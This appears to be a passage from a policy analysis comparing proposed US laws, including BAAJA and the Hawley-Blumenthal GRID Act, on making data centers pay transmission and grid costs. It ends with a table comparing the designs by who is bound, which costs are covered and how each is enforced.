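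For regional lines, the draft relies on voluntary contributions from data center companies. For example, if a grid operator had selected a $500 million line, a company could offer to fund $200 million of it in return for a right to transmission service that the line makes possible. Everyone else would pay for the remaining $300 million, saving them $24 million in the first year. The offer could not affect whether the operator selected the line for its regional plan.

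A company has little reason to fund a line voluntarily if others will pay for it anyway. It would need something in return, such as an earlier connection, and Latitude Media describes the bill as offering a quicker path to companies that fund upgrades. The number that accept would depend on how valuable FERC made the right to connect earlier.

BAAJA seems to have kept the basic design, in which Congress orders FERC to write a rule that makes large customers pay for transmission. It is stronger than the August bill on price if Goggin and colleagues are right that data centers must pay more and that the extra money must reduce other customers' charges. A refundable payment would do neither. BAAJA also covers much smaller data centers.

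The negotiators dropped factories and other large users. They also seem to have dropped the broad grant of jurisdiction over connections, the part most likely to provoke the states. Summaries of BAAJA don't mention the option to build, the voluntary funding of regional lines or the collateral rules, but any of these could still be in the nearly 500-page bill.

Some of BAAJA's provisions, including the optional state policies and separate reporting of sales, have no counterpart in the August bill. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) also describes a Data Center Community Assistance Program, which will offer technical consulting to local governments.

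### Moving data centers off the grid

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a much more drastic approach in their *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act*. It is also called the GRID Act, but it has almost nothing in common with Heinrich's. Starting 180 days after enactment, it would bar private companies from building or operating a data center of 20 MW or more unless all of its energy, including backup power, came from sources separate from the grid. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is more than three times the highest transmission charge that the Zone A data center would face under any of the pricing formulas.

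Data centers that are already running could stay connected for up to ten years if they held a "Zero Rate Effect Certificate" and renewed it every year. Before issuing one, the Energy Department would study the data center's effect on connection costs, peak demand, capacity charges and wholesale prices, and would have to find that it does not increase other customers' rates. A data center that failed the test could still qualify by paying credits to offset the increase. Households' rates would take priority over other customers' rates.

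Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) describes the bill as one of the first bipartisan proposals on data-center costs and reports arguments for and against it from AI and energy interests. The case for it is quite strong. A data center with no grid connection needs no network upgrades, so nobody has to decide which upgrades it caused. It also cannot leave behind an unused power line, and it does not bid in the capacity auction. The bill would bind companies directly, so a state regulator could not undo the benefit by dividing costs the old way. It would also protect PJM customers from the capacity costs that BAAJA probably does not cover.

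The main objection is that a data center off the grid contributes nothing to the cost of the grid. In Zone A, under averaged pricing, keeping the data center off the grid saves other customers $28 million a year if upgrades are costly. If upgrades are cheap, those customers miss out on $14 million a year in savings that connecting it would have brought. Under "and" pricing, they miss out on $35 million a year, or about $29 for each household, whatever the upgrades cost.

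On transmission alone, BAAJA weakens the case for the GRID Act, because a data center that pays for its own upgrades doesn't harm its neighbors by connecting. But the earlier estimate for capacity, $104 to $134 a year for each PJM household, is several times the $29, so where power plants are scarce, households might be better off if new data centers did not connect.

That comparison makes the GRID Act look somewhat better than it is, because off-grid data centers would still affect the rest of the energy system. Many of these sites would burn natural gas, and their demand could raise gas prices for home heating and ordinary power plants. They would also compete with utilities for turbines. Households would still pay part of the price increase indirectly.

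An isolated data center would also need its own backup generators, whereas power plants on a shared grid can back one another up. A 1,000 MW data center with ten 100 MW generators might need two more in case one broke down while another was under repair. At $2 billion per 1,000 MW, the two spares would cost $400 million, or $48 million a year. The company would pay for them, but some companies could not manage without the grid at all. JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development* makes this point about a bill from Senator Tom Cotton, which would make it easier for large users to build separate systems but would not require it, so a company could leave the grid only where that made sense for the site.

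The ten-year limit could also create the stranded costs that the bill is supposed to prevent. If the Zone A data center left the grid ten years after the utility finished its $600 million of upgrades, the equipment would still cost about $61 million the following year. Other customers would pay that unless a new customer took over the capacity or the data center had agreed to an exit fee. The yearly certificates would also be hard to administer. The Energy Department would have to decide whether each site raised other people's rates, and researchers disagree about such effects even for whole states.

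### Breadth of costs and force of obligation

| Design | Who is bound | Costs covered | Who enforces it | If a state or company does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Nobody, legally | Generation and delivery | Nobody | Old rates continue |
| H.R. 9340 | States and self-regulated utilities, but only to consider a standard | Generation, transmission and distribution | State courts, for the hearing only | Old rates continue |
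| GRID Savings Act | Utilities and large customers | Dedicated lines; network upgrades as a loan | FERC | FERC can impose terms |
| BAAJA | FERC and utilities, and data centers through them | Probably transmission only | FERC | The federal charge still applies, but a state can cancel most of the household saving |
| Hawley-Blumenthal GRID Act | Data center companies | All grid costs, by avoiding them | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day |

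The measures that cover generation costs while keeping data centers on the grid don't require anyone to charge them for those costs, and the measures that FERC would enforce cover little beyond transmission. This is largely because the Federal Power Act leaves retail rates to the states, so a binding federal rule on generation and distribution costs would have to override state control. The GRID Act avoids this trade-off by removing data centers from the system that the states and FERC regulate, but they would then not contribute to that system's costs.

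Weaker obligations also win votes more easily. Three House members voted against H.R. 9340, while BAAJA passed the House by 249 to 176. The strength of the obligation explains only part of this gap, because most of BAAJA's opponents objected to its environmental provisions, not to the data center charge.

A state faces less of a trade-off than Congress. Its regulator can set binding rules for the utilities it oversees and cover generation, local distribution and the retail share of transmission in a single rate case. But the state still needs FERC to move the cost of a regional line to another state.
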